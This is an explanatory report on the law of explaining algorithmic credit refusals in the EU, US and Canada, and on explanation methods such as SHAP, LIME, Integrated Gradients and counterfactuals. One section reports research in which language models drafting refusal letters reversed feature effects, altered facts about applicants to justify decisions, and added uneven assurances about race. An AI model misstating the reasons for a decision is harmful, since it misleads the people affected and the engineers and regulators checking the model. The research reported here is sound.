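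These duties had little force at first because the AI Office received its enforcement powers only on 2 August 2026, as the law firm Cooley notes. According to FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), providers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. This later deadline applies to Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025.

In the United States, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on the largest, or "frontier", models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Large developers must publish a safety framework and a report with each new model. They must also protect whistleblowers and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. They may black out trade secrets in what they publish if they describe and justify the redactions.

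New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028.

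The Illinois audits may be the most useful of these measures to outsiders, because from 2028 a large developer will not be able to avoid one by refusing to cooperate, whereas METR's reviews depend on Anthropic's consent. But all three laws are about catastrophes such as attacks with biological weapons, so the reports they require will tell a customer little about whether a language model misreads loan applications.

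Banks also owe explanations to their supervisors. Canada's OSFI guideline on model risk, E-23, takes effect on 1 May 2027 and covers AI as well as older statistical models. OSFI expects banks and insurers to keep an inventory of their models, rate the risk of each one, and document, test and monitor the riskier ones more closely. A Canadian bank that cannot explain how its credit model behaves will have to answer to OSFI. The guideline does not give refused applicants a right to ask for an explanation, but they may benefit if OSFI makes the bank fix a fault that affected them.

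### What the refused applicant can demand

In the EU, the applicant's best tool is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which predates the AI Act. It entitles people to a copy of the data an organisation holds about them and, if a computer alone made an important decision about them, to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lawyers argued for years over whether this amounted to a right to an explanation, until the Court of Justice of the European Union settled the question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* in February 2025.

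A mobile phone operator refused a woman in Austria a €10-a-month contract because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had automatically assessed her as a poor risk. The agency told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting" and claimed that trade secrecy protected the rest. In October 2019 an Austrian court ruled that this was not enough. The agency gave her nothing more, and the city of Vienna, responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the agency had already complied. When she sued again, the Vienna court noticed that the information the agency had given her showed very good credit standing, so it could hardly be a true account of why the agency had rated her a poor risk.

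The Court of Justice held that people in her position have "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated mechanism worked and of the result it produced. The organisation must explain the procedure and principles it "actually applied" to the person's data, concisely and in language she can understand. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step satisfies this requirement. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

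If the bank in our example is in the EU and its cut-off alone decided the case, the applicant can write to the bank for an explanation and a copy of her data, and the bank must normally reply within a month, free of charge. The explanation would probably be sufficient if the bank listed the data it used, said that her recent change of address had raised her score from 0.45 to 0.62, and told her how long she would have to stay at the new address to pass. A file containing all 500 decision trees would not be a lawful explanation, and neither would a statement that the bank considered "various financial factors". The copy of her data could also show her that the bank had mixed up her debts with her namesake's.

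The bank cannot refuse to answer just by calling its model a trade secret. According to Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, it must show the disputed information privately to a data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the applicant may see. datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring* reports that Austrian law had generally ruled out access that would reveal a trade secret, which the Court found incompatible with EU law. In practice, the bank can probably withhold its source code, exact parameters and other borrowers' records, but it will find it much harder to justify withholding the applicant's own data or the main reasons it rejected her application.

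This right has two serious weaknesses. Enforcing it can be slow, since the Court's judgment came more than five years after the Austrian customer first won. It also applies only if the decision was fully automated, and the bank may say that a loan officer made it. In *SCHUFA* (December 2023), the Court held that a credit agency's score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. By the same logic, the right should still apply if an officer approves whatever the model recommends, but not if the officer really reconsiders each case.

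Article 86 of the AI Act formally fills this gap. It gives a person the right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the role a high-risk system played in a decision and of the decision's main elements, even if an official made the final decision. The right covers the systems listed in Annex III, with one exception that does not concern credit. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Article 86 does not apply where other EU law already provides the same right.

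It is doubtful whether the applicant can use Article 86 today. The Omnibus postponed only Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, as the European Commission's *Article 86* page shows, so the right has formally applied since 2 August 2026. But the rule that classifies systems as high-risk is in one of the postponed sections. A bank could argue that no credit model is legally high-risk until December 2027, so nobody has the right yet. The applicant could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III, which includes credit scoring, and that the legislators could have postponed the article too.

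The applicant has the stronger argument, but the exemption for existing systems may still defeat her claim. Under this exemption, the Act applies to "operators" of high-risk systems already in use before December 2027 only if the design changes significantly after that date. Operators include deployers such as the bank, and every model that a bank uses today is an existing system. She could object that the Omnibus presents the exemption mainly as a way to give providers time, not as a way to deny people explanations. A court may have to decide, and until one does, an applicant would be unwise to rely on Article 86 alone. She may not even know to ask for an explanation, because the duty to tell people that a high-risk system helped to decide about them is also in a postponed section.

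An American applicant has a more limited right that is easier to use. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender that refuses credit must send an adverse-action notice, normally within 30 days. The notice must either give the specific main reasons for the refusal, such as "length of residence", or tell her that she can request them. Saying only that she did not reach the required score is not specific enough. The lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against her, so it can keep the model secret. If the lender used a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires another notice, a duty that also applies to employers, landlords and insurers (Federal Register, 2024). This notice must name the agency that supplied the report and explain how to get a free copy, so she can check whether the debts in it are hers.

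The CFPB (2022), the US consumer-finance regulator, confirmed that lenders must give applicants specific reasons even if they use complex algorithms. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Circular 2022-03* explains that this included models so opaque that the lender could not accurately identify the reasons. The CFPB withdrew this guidance on 12 May 2025, and Krieg DeVault, another law firm, lists it among 67 documents that the bureau withdrew, partly to reduce the compliance burden. The statute and Regulation B did not change, so a lender that cannot give specific reasons is still breaking the law. But the CFPB no longer tells lenders that complexity is no excuse, and they may reasonably conclude that it is less likely to take action against them.

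### How accurate must an explanation be?

All these laws require the explanation to be true in some sense. The Court of Justice requires it to describe the principles "actually applied", and the official commentary on Regulation B requires the reasons to accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered. None of them specifies how to measure accuracy or how much error is acceptable. If the bank's software correctly identified the most important reason in 80% of refusals, no rule would establish whether that was enough or require the bank to find out the figure.

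Even for a simple scorecard, the law can allow a lender to give two different main reasons for rejecting the same applicant. The commentary on Regulation B lets the lender compare her either with people who only just passed or with all applicants, and report the features on which she fell furthest behind. Say she gets 20 points for income and 5 for time at her address. People who only just passed average 25 and 18 points, so she is 5 behind on income and 13 behind on address, and the rejection letter should name her address. All applicants average 40 and 20, so she is 20 behind on income and 15 behind on address, and the main reason is her income. Both letters are lawful and correct, but they would lead her to do different things. With a more complex model, the lender has many more such choices, and the reason it gives may also change when it retrains the model.

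The legislators left the method open partly on purpose. The GDPR's preamble says that protection should not depend on the technique used, because companies could otherwise escape the rules by changing techniques. The commentary on Regulation B also does not prescribe one method for selecting reasons. In the AI Act, the legislators set general requirements for high-risk systems and left the technical solutions to standards bodies, which can revise a standard more easily than Parliament can amend a law. This is sensible in principle, but delays in producing the standards are also why the Article 13 instructions will not arrive before December 2027.

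Article 86 seems to have received less thought. Researchers at AlgoSoc observed that it entered the Act "relatively quietly", with little discussion of what it would mean. BEUC's *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from the European federation of consumer organisations, asks for official guidelines on what an explanation must contain. BEUC thinks an explanation should let a consumer recognise a possible breach of her rights and decide whether to complain, and that a company that refuses to explain should have to say why. These are good proposals, but they concern how useful an explanation is to its reader, so a clear, detailed letter that gives the wrong reason could satisfy most of them.

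A law could let the bank choose any explanation method but require it to test how often the reasons match what the model does and to show the results to its regulator. The CFPB's withdrawn circular came close to this. A footnote warned that explanations generated by a separate method after training only approximate the model, and that a lender relying on them must be able to validate the approximation, which may not be possible for less interpretable models.

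## How do explanation tools account for a single decision?

A bank that must give an applicant specific reasons for a refusal can read them directly from its model if the model is simple enough. Otherwise, the bank runs separate software that examines the trained model and produces a post-hoc explanation. The choice of software affects which reasons the applicant gets, because the main methods are designed to answer different questions.

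### Reading the model itself

An inherently interpretable model is simple enough to be its own explanation. As Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, put it, the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself. Suppose the applicant's bank still used a scorecard with a pass mark of 90. Hers might look like this:

| Feature | Her answer | Her points | Next band up |
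|---|---|---|---|
| Income | £30,000 | 20 | 25 (from £35,000) |
| Time at address | Under a year | 5 | 18 (from three years) |
| Missed payments | None | 30 | Already the maximum |
| Card limit in use | 70% | 12 | 17 (below 50%) |
| Time in job | Four years | 15 | 20 (from five years) |

She has 82 points and needs eight more. Three years at her address would add 13, which is enough. She could also pass by using less of her card limit and staying another year in her job, which would add five points each. She can see from the table where she lost points and what would get her the loan. The loan officer and the regulator can also use it to see every feature the bank scores.

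The scorecard does not show why three years at an address earn 13 extra points, or whether people who have just moved repay less often. Answering those questions requires data on past loans. The scorecard also does not show the main reason for the decision, since she could have scored higher on four of the five lines.

With a rule list, the bank instead applies a short series of rules in order and stops at the first that fits. One rule might refuse anyone who missed a payment in the past year, and the next might refuse anyone who has lived at her address for under a year and uses more than half of her card limit. The first rule doesn't apply to the applicant but the second does, so the second is the whole explanation, and she can see that escaping either of its conditions would be enough to avoid it.

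*Trade-offs in Financial AI* (Evite, Svetlova and Bucur, 2026) reports that scorecards, decision trees and rule lists remain common in regulated lending because they are easy to audit, though they may predict less well on complex data. They also stop being interpretable if they grow too large. For example, a model that adds up points for 800 features uses only simple addition, but it has too many features for anyone to take in.

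### LIME: a simple model of the neighbourhood

A boosted-tree model has no table of weights to read. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) proposed LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), a method that builds a small one around a single case. The software only needs to send the model inputs and read the scores, without looking inside it.

To explain the applicant's risk score of 0.62, LIME makes several thousand altered copies of her application, with different incomes, debts and times at her address, and has the bank's model score each one. It then weights each copy by how closely it resembles the original. The usual formula is exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance from her application and σ controls how fast the weight falls. With σ set to 1, a copy at distance 0.5 has a weight of 0.78 and a copy at distance 2 has a weight of 0.02. LIME then fits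 a linear model, which works like a small scorecard, to the weighted copies. It uses only a handful of features and chooses the points for each so that the scorecard's results are as close as possible to the bank model's. Ribeiro and colleagues report that a laptop could do all this in under three seconds for a model with 1,000 trees, using 5,000 copies.

The result describes how the score tends to respond to small changes to this case. This is most useful to the bank's engineers, who can use it to spot a model that relies on irrelevant details. Ribeiro and colleagues demonstrated this with a program that sorted online posts by whether they were about Christianity or atheism. LIME showed that the program was relying on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which came from the message headers and had nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of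 those were about atheism. The program was still right on 94% of posts it had not seen, so an engineer who saw only that figure would have trusted it.

The applicant has to be more careful with LIME's output. Suppose the bank's model adds 0.17 to her risk until she has lived at her address for two years, then removes the penalty all at once. If LIME fits a straight line to copies spread evenly between zero and four years, ignoring the weights for simplicity, the line falls by about 0.06 a year. She would conclude that waiting a year helps a little, when in fact it does nothing unless it brings her to the two-year mark, which gets her the loan. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that no faithful linear explanation may exist if the model is highly non-linear even close to the case. They suggest measuring how well the line fits the copies and showing the user the result.

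### SHAP: sharing out the difference

*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) calls Shapley values the de facto standard for attribution, which gives each input feature a number for its contribution to the output. Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who earned it together. Lundberg and Lee treated the features as the players and the model's output as the payoff, and named the method SHAP.

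A small model makes the arithmetic easier to follow. Suppose the applicant also tries a second lender, whose model looks only at income and debts. It produces an approval score, so a high number is good, and the lender accepts anyone with 0.50 or more. These are some of its scores:

| Income | Debts of £5,000 | Debts of £15,000 |
|---|---|---|
| £45,000 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| £30,000 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| £20,000 | 0.20 | 0.00 |

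The applicant earns £30,000 and owes £15,000, so she scores 0.10. Half of the lender's other applicants earn £45,000 and half earn £20,000, and all of them owe £5,000. Their average score, 0.50, is the baseline. Her score differs from the baseline by −0.40, which SHAP splits into a contribution from her income and one from her debts.

To find out what a feature contributed, the software reveals her features one at a time and fills in the rest from the other applicants. If it knows only her income, it combines £30,000 with other people's debts, and the average score is 0.40. If it knows only her debts, it combines £15,000 with other people's incomes, which gives 0.60 for half of them and 0.00 for the rest, or 0.30 on average. With both features known, the score is 0.10. The contribution of each feature depends on which the software reveals first:

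| Order | Change from income | Change from debts |
|---|---|---|
| Income, then debts | 0.50 to 0.40 = −0.10 | 0.40 to 0.10 = −0.30 |
| Debts, then income | 0.30 to 0.10 = −0.20 | 0.50 to 0.30 = −0.20 |
| Average | −0.15 | −0.25 |

SHAP averages the results from both orders because neither order is more correct. Income receives −0.15 and debts receive −0.25. These add up to the −0.40 that needed explaining, a property called additivity.

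For a model with n features, the Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here S is a set of features that does not include i, |S| is the number of features in it, and v(S) is the average score when the software has only the features in S. The sum runs over every such set. The fraction is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. With two features, income has only two such sets, the empty set and the set containing debts, and the fraction is ½ for both. The formula gives ½ × (0.40 − 0.50) + ½ × (0.10 − 0.30) = −0.15, as before.

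Lundberg and Lee defended this formula by showing that it is the only additive attribution with two further properties. First, a feature missing from the input receives zero. Second, if the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other features are, its attribution does not fall.

The number of sets doubles with each added feature, so a model with 20 features has more than a million. Software can calculate the values exactly for tree models by using their structure. *Verified SHAP* (Boetius, Bassan and colleagues, 2026) explains that exact calculation is generally too slow for neural networks, so software usually has to estimate the values from a sample of sets. One popular estimator, Kernel SHAP, is LIME's procedure with a different weighting. It gives the most weight to copies that keep almost all or almost none of the applicant's features, and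 with these weights the fitted line returns Shapley values.

SHAP is much simpler for a scorecard. If the software fills in missing features with values from all applicants, each feature's attribution is the applicant's points for that feature minus the average points for it. The two methods in the official commentary on Regulation B amount to this calculation with different baselines, one using all applicants and the other only those who narrowly passed.

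### Compared with whom?

An attribution always explains why a case got one score rather than another. As *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) observes, the usual baseline compares her score with the average, and there may be no real case with the average score. The second lender's other applicants all score either 0.80 or 0.20, so nobody has the average score of 0.50.

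The applicant more likely wants to know why the lender refused her when it accepted other people. In *The Explanation Game*, Merrick and Taly (2019) argue that whoever asks for the explanation should choose the comparison that fits their question. The people the second lender accepts earn £45,000, owe £5,000 and score 0.80. Compared with them, her income moves her score by −0.40 if the software reveals it first and by −0.50 if it reveals it last, an average of −0.45. Debts again receive −0.25. Changing the baseline from everyone to the people accepted therefore makes her income, rather than her debts, the main reason for the refusal.

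The people the lender refuses earn £20,000, less than she does, so compared with them her income receives +0.15. The original figure of −0.15 is the average of −0.45 and +0.15. Merrick and Taly proved that whenever the software fills in missing features from a group of real cases, the attribution is the average of separate comparisons with each member of the group. A small attribution can therefore result from large effects that cancel out. In their model of hourly bicycle rentals, the time of day contributed only about 3 to a prediction of 210 rentals, yet it had the largest effect in more than 60% of the individual comparisons.

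They found a milder version of the same problem in real loan data from the American company Lending Club. A boosted-tree model gave a high-income borrower a predicted default risk of 0.28, too high for a lender that accepts only the best 15% of applications. When the borrower was compared with all applicants, credit score, income and ratio of debt to income each received an attribution of 0.00. When the borrower was compared with accepted applicants, they received 0.02, 0.02 and 0.03. The number of recently opened accounts ranked first both times, at 0.10 and 0.11, so the main reason did not change. But a letter based on the comparison with all applicants would have implied that the other three features played no part.

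Attributions can add up correctly even if the lender chose a poor baseline. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) makes this point about its own method, which compares refused applicants with ones who passed. It also notes that an attribution to a group of related features may not be specific enough for the lender to know what to write. If "revolving credit" counted against an applicant, the cause could be a high balance, a low credit limit or the ratio between them, and she would need to address each differently.

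The software also needs a rule for filling in missing features. It can draw values from anyone in the data, or only from people who resemble the person being assessed in the features already revealed. Merrick and Taly tested the second approach, which is how Lundberg and Lee originally defined SHAP, on an imaginary hiring model that recommends every man and no women. In their made-up data, all the good lifters were men. For a man who was a good lifter, SHAP gave sex and lifting ability 0.05 each, although the model ignores lifting ability. A regulator who saw those figures would think the model depended on sex only half as much as it does.

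Drawing the missing values without regard to the known ones avoids this error, but it can create implausible applicants, such as someone with an income of £20,000 and a £900,000 mortgage. Researchers describe this as a choice between being true to the model and being true to the data. Being true to the model seems better for a refusal letter, since a feature that the model ignores cannot be among the factors the lender actually considered.

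SHAP's raw output suits engineers and trained analysts. In the study by Oliveira e Silva and colleagues, case reviewers saw the attributions as a bar chart beside the model's score, with short standard phrases describing the main factors. Few loan applicants could do much with a list of 20 decimals. In its official commentary, the CFPB says that more than four reasons are unlikely to help applicants, so a lender normally reports only the largest attributions, and the reasons in its letter to the applicant don't account for the whole score.

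### Gradients for images and text

A bank that uses a neural network to read scanned payslips or written statements has thousands of pixels or words to explain, and revealing them in different orders would take very long. But it can calculate the gradient, which measures how fast the score changes when one input number changes slightly. One pass backwards through the network gives the gradient for every pixel at once. (This does not work for boosted trees, whose scores move in steps and are flat in between.)

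The gradient can miss an important input. Suppose a score rises from 0 to 1 as some input goes from 0 to 1, and stays at 1 after that. If the input is 3, the gradient is zero, although the score would collapse without that input. Integrated Gradients fixes this by moving gradually from a baseline to the real input and averaging the gradients along the way. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, give the formula, which for a single baseline x′ is

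attribution of input j = (xⱼ − x′ⱼ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xⱼ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

In the example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 for the first third of the path and 0 for the rest. The average gradient is ⅓, and multiplying it by the distance of 3 gives 1, which equals the difference in score. Integrated Gradients is therefore additive, like SHAP.

It depends on its baseline in the same way. People commonly use a black image as the baseline for pictures and an empty text for writing. With a black image, a black pixel always receives zero credit because it is identical to the baseline. On a scanned payslip, the software would give no credit to the black ink of the figures and all of it to the paper around them. An engineer can allow for this and use the map to check whether the network relies on the income line or the employer's logo, but an applicant would get little from the map.

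### Counterfactuals: searching for a different outcome

A counterfactual explanation states what would have had to be different for the applicant to get the loan. To find one, the bank first decides which features may change and in which direction; her age, for example, cannot decrease. It then assigns a penalty to each kind of change and searches for the feasible change with the lowest penalty that takes her over the threshold. In symbols, it looks for the feasible application x′ with the lowest penalty(x, x′) such that f(x′) ≥ 0.50. The software runs each candidate through the real model, so the bank can confirm the result by scoring the changed application. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend querying the model directly like this over guessing from attributions what a change would do.

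Suppose that the second lender's scores rise evenly with income between the rows of the table. With debts of £15,000, the applicant would reach 0.50 at an income of £42,000. If she paid off £10,000 of her debts, an income of £34,000 would be enough. Counted in pounds, the first option requires a change of £12,000 and the second a change of £14,000, so the software would recommend the first as the smaller change. But if the lender decides that an extra pound of income is three times as hard to find as a pound of repayment, the weighted totals become 36,000 and 22,000, and the software would recommend the second. The model is the same in both cases, and the recommendation depends on weights that someone at the lender chose. A better practice would be to show her both options.

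*Rational Shapley Values* (2021) observes that people who ask for an explanation usually have a particular alternative outcome in mind, and features they would rather leave out of the explanation. Counterfactuals suit such people well. The applicant can use one without knowing anything about models or baselines, and a loan officer can see how close she came to a different outcome. Counterfactuals also fit the European Court of Justice's suggestion that a company might explain how far different data would have changed the result.

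However, a counterfactual doesn't show what set her apart from other applicants, or whether the model treated her fairly. If the model gave every woman a lower score, the bank could still truthfully tell her that £42,000 would have been enough, because the search leaves out features she cannot change. A regulator looking for discrimination should run the opposite search, changing only her sex.

The advice also assumes that she can change one thing without affecting another. On the first bank's scorecard, moving to a job that pays £35,000 would gain her five points for income but could lose her the 15 she has for four years with her current employer. The bank may also have retrained its model by the time she applies again.

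### Two letters about one refusal

The second lender could explain the refusal to the applicant in two ways. A letter using SHAP with the average applicant as the baseline would say that her debts were the main reason, followed by her income. A letter using the counterfactual with the smallest change in pounds would say that the lender would have approved her if she had earned £42,000. Both letters would be accurate, because an attribution describes what moved her score away from a baseline, while a counterfactual describes what would have changed the outcome.

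If she gets only the SHAP letter, she may well pay off £10,000 of her debts and apply again. Her debts did lower her score, but this repayment would raise it only from 0.10 to 0.40, short of the 0.50 she needs, and the lender would refuse her again. The gain of 0.30 also differs in size from the −0.25 attributed to her debts, because the attribution is an average over two orders and does not predict the effect of repayment. *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* (2021) criticises ordinary SHAP for its arbitrary choice of baseline and for not showing which way to change each feature. Using accepted applicants as the baseline would have put income first, but it still would not have told her how much she needed to earn.

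The counterfactual letter leaves out her debts, which could be a problem in the United States. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* states that a lender there may not omit any factor that was a principal reason for the refusal. The omission could also leave her thinking that the debts did not count against her.

Sending both kinds of information would solve most of this. The letter could say that her debts and her income both lowered her score, and that paying off £10,000 alone would not have been enough. It could add that she would have passed with an income of £42,000, or £34,000 if she had also repaid the £10,000. This explanation takes only a few lines, and she could act on every part of it.

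### Turning the numbers into prose

Lenders can write that letter using fixed phrases, one for each feature, but some institutions are experimenting with language models that turn attributions into prose. Evite and colleagues list relationship managers, call-centre staff and compliance officers among the intended readers. The software typically gives the language model the applicant's details, her score, the largest SHAP values and some instructions on style.

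*Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens, 2026) tested this step with five language models and 100 unfavourable decisions from each of four datasets, including loan applications from 1970s Germany. In one example, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote to a refused applicant that the length of the loan had counted most against the application, and that 48 months was far longer than the average of about 18 among approved applicants. The comparison is useful, but a list of SHAP values alone would not have contained it, and the researchers had to supply the average separately.

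The language models also made false statements about the decisions. On the German loans, Claude Sonnet 4.6 correctly stated whether a feature had helped or hurt the applicant 98% of the time, but OpenAI's much smaller GPT-4o mini did so only about 60% of the time. Across all four datasets, 86% of such errors presented a feature that had helped the person as a reason for the bad outcome. For example, the German credit model surprisingly treated having no checking account as a point in the applicant's favour, and GPT-4o mini got this wrong every time. Van den Bulck and colleagues call these errors "plausible falsehoods". They are particularly harmful in an explanation because they remove the surprising facts that might lead an applicant to complain or an engineer to look for a fault.

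Sometimes the language model also changed the facts about the person. In a dataset of Saudi employees, GPT-4o mini described people who had received outside job offers as having few, apparently because this made the decision easier to justify. It also applied a fixed assumption about work experience, reversing the effect of having one to five years of it in 37 of 39 cases. More women than men had that much experience, so the model described the most important feature correctly for only 37% of women, compared with 70% of men. Nothing suggests that it was responding to sex itself.

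More capable models largely avoided these errors but made a different one. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was given the race of applicants refused by a hypothetical law school, 38% of its letters to non-white applicants included an assurance that race or other protected characteristics had played no part, compared with 12% of its letters to white applicants. The letters were limited to 250 words, so the assurance left less room for explaining the decision. Non-white applicants' letters covered about 15% of the less important features when the model was given their race and 28% when it was not. Only the two most expensive models produced letters without significant differences between groups, and only when the protected characteristics were withheld. Newer models will probably make fewer factual errors, but a bank that runs a small model on its own computers to protect customers' data may not benefit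 for some time.

Automatic checking can catch many of the mistakes. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (He and Martens, 2026) describes a system in which a language model extracts each claim about a feature's value, direction and rank from a finished text. A simple program compares these claims with the SHAP table, and the writing model then revises the text to correct any errors. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 did both the extracting and the rewriting, the number of unfaithful texts fell from 30 in 100 to 6 after one revision and 3 after two. The starting texts were the worst of four batches from another model, so they had many errors to correct. A further step to make the texts flow better made the rankings less accurate on four of the five datasets.

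Fixed phrases may still be safer for a short refusal letter, since they cannot invent a job offer or reverse the effect of a bank account. Prose is more useful when a reader needs context or wants to ask further questions. In either case, the program He and Martens used checks the text only against the SHAP table, on the assumption that the table is faithful to the model. If the attributions are wrong, a letter can pass every check and still give the applicant the wrong reason.

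## Why can explanations of a complex model be unreliable?

The attributions behind a bank's refusal letter can mislead an applicant even if the bank's software works as intended. The software may only be able to estimate them. Even exact attributions may be the answer to a different question from hers. And an equally accurate model, trained on the same data, might have led to different reasons for the same refusal.

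### Too many combinations to check

For a model with 30 features, an exact SHAP explanation requires evaluating 2³⁰ sets of features, or about a billion. If the software fills in missing features with values from 100 other applicants, explaining one refusal exactly takes about 107 billion runs of the model, or about 30 hours at a million runs a second.

There is a shortcut for some models but probably not for others, because calculating Shapley values is in general "#P-hard" (pronounced "sharp-P hard"). #P is a class of counting problems, such as counting how many ways of setting a list of variables to true or false would satisfy a logical formula. A fast method for any #P-hard problem would give a fast method for every problem in #P. "Fast" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as its cube, instead of doubling with each added feature.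 Nobody knows a fast method for #P-hard problems, and most computer scientists believe there is none.

Attributions add up to the difference between a network's output and a baseline, so they can be used to count inputs. Suppose a network takes 30 yes-or-no answers and outputs 1 for "accept" or 0 for "refuse", and the baseline is its average output over all possible sets of answers. If the attributions for an accepted application sum to 0.75, the average output is 0.25, so the network accepts a quarter of the 2³⁰ possible applications, or about 268 million. Anyone who could calculate the attributions quickly could also count the accepted applications quickly. *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks* (2025) uses this connection to prove that the calculation is #P-hard even for a "binarised" network with one hidden layer, whose units can output only two values. In the proof, each hidden unit checks one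 clause of a logical formula, so counting the accepted inputs means counting the formula's solutions.

*On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues, 2025) shows that the difficulty of calculating Shapley values depends on the model and on how the software fills in missing features. For linear models, single decision trees and the summed score of many trees, the calculation is fast if the software fills in missing features from one reference applicant or from anyone in the data. If it uses only records that match the applicant on the features already revealed, the problem becomes NP-hard even for a single tree. For the types of neural network it covers, the paper proves that the calculation is hard even with one reference applicant, the simplest version of SHAP.

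The difficulty of explaining a model with many trees also depends on which output is being explained. Software can explain a summed score one tree at a time and add up the results. It cannot do this for the verdict of "accept" or "refuse", because whether one tree's number changes the verdict depends on all the other trees. Marzouk and colleagues proved that explaining the verdict is NP-hard. The bank can therefore get exact attributions for the summed score of its 500 trees, but no known fast method always works for the yes-or-no decision the applicant received.

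These results concern worst cases, and a particular neural network may be easier. Boetius and colleagues exploit this with their program VeriSHAP. It sorts the sets of features into groups and calculates upper and lower limits on a feature's effect that hold for every set in a group. If the limits are too far apart, it splits the group and recalculates them. The limits always enclose the true attribution, and they eventually meet.

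In tests, a standard program that checks every set of features ran out of memory beyond about a million sets. VeriSHAP found exact values for a network with 25 features, which has 34 million sets, in a median time of 316 seconds. For a network with 60 features and more than 10¹⁸ sets, it took 13 seconds to narrow each attribution to within 10% of the network's output. It took 34 seconds to find exact values for an image divided into 64 squares, because it could establish that many sets gave the same result. But it didn't produce tight limits on three datasets with fewer than 60 features, so a bank can't tell from the number of features whether the method will work.

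With limits like these, the bank could check whether its letter lists the reasons in the right order. If the attribution to debts lies between −0.27 and −0.23 and the attribution to income between −0.17 and −0.13, debts are certainly the bigger reason. If the two ranges overlap, the order is still unknown. Ordinary estimators such as Kernel SHAP produce one number without a margin of error. The bank can find the margin by repeating the estimate, but this can be slow. On one network, 100 repetitions took 346 seconds, while VeriSHAP found the exact answer in 25 seconds.

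Computation is therefore a serious obstacle for neural networks but a much smaller one for boosted trees. The remaining problems affect both, because they arise even when every attribution is exact.

### A correct answer to a different question

Suppose a lender gives an applicant f(x) = 4x − x² points for having x credit cards:

| Cards | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points | 0 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 0 | −5 |

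The lender uses a person with no cards, who gets 0 points, as the baseline. Since the number of cards is the only feature, an additive method must attribute the whole difference from the baseline to it. An applicant with three cards therefore gets an attribution of +3. She could easily conclude that cards help her and apply for a fourth, which would make her lose all three points. An applicant with four cards gets an attribution of 0. A letter based on that attribution would not mention his cards, although he would gain three points by cancelling one.

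Both attributions are correct. They compare the applicants with someone who has no cards, but the applicants want to know what would happen if they had one card more or fewer.

Bilodeau and colleagues proved that this weakness affects every attribution method that is both additive and linear, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A method is linear if, for any model that adds up one function per feature, it gives each feature the attribution that feature would get if its function were the whole model.

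The theorem also makes two assumptions. First, part of the baseline must lie outside the range of values the user is asking about, as zero cards does if she is asking about two to four. Second, the type of model must be flexible enough to combine any given behaviour inside that range with straight-line segments outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size can do this, but linear models cannot, so the theorem does not apply to linear models.

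Now suppose someone uses a rule to judge from the attributions alone whether the score is rising or falling near the applicant. The rule's specificity is the lowest probability, over all rising models, that it correctly answers "rising". Its sensitivity is the lowest probability, over all falling models, that it correctly answers "falling". The theorem states that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for both, and always answering "rising" gives 1 and 0. These strategies ignore the model, yet no rule based on the attributions can guarantee a better combination. The same is true for any other pair of behaviours, such as a score that responds to a feature and one that does not.

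The proof works by changing the model between the baseline and the applicant's neighbourhood, which can give the attribution any value without changing the model's behaviour near her. For example, a second lender that gives f(x) = x points would also produce an attribution of +3 for three cards, but with that lender a fourth card would help. Someone who knows only that the attribution is +3 can't tell the two lenders apart.

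Ordinary training may rarely produce such awkward models, so Bilodeau and colleagues tested this possibility in two ways. They first analysed a very simple family of curves with a randomly chosen parameter, and found that the attribution had the wrong sign at least a quarter of the time. Then they trained ten neural networks on each of eight public datasets, including one of credit approvals. For 20 cases from each dataset, they raised and lowered one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and recorded how the output changed.

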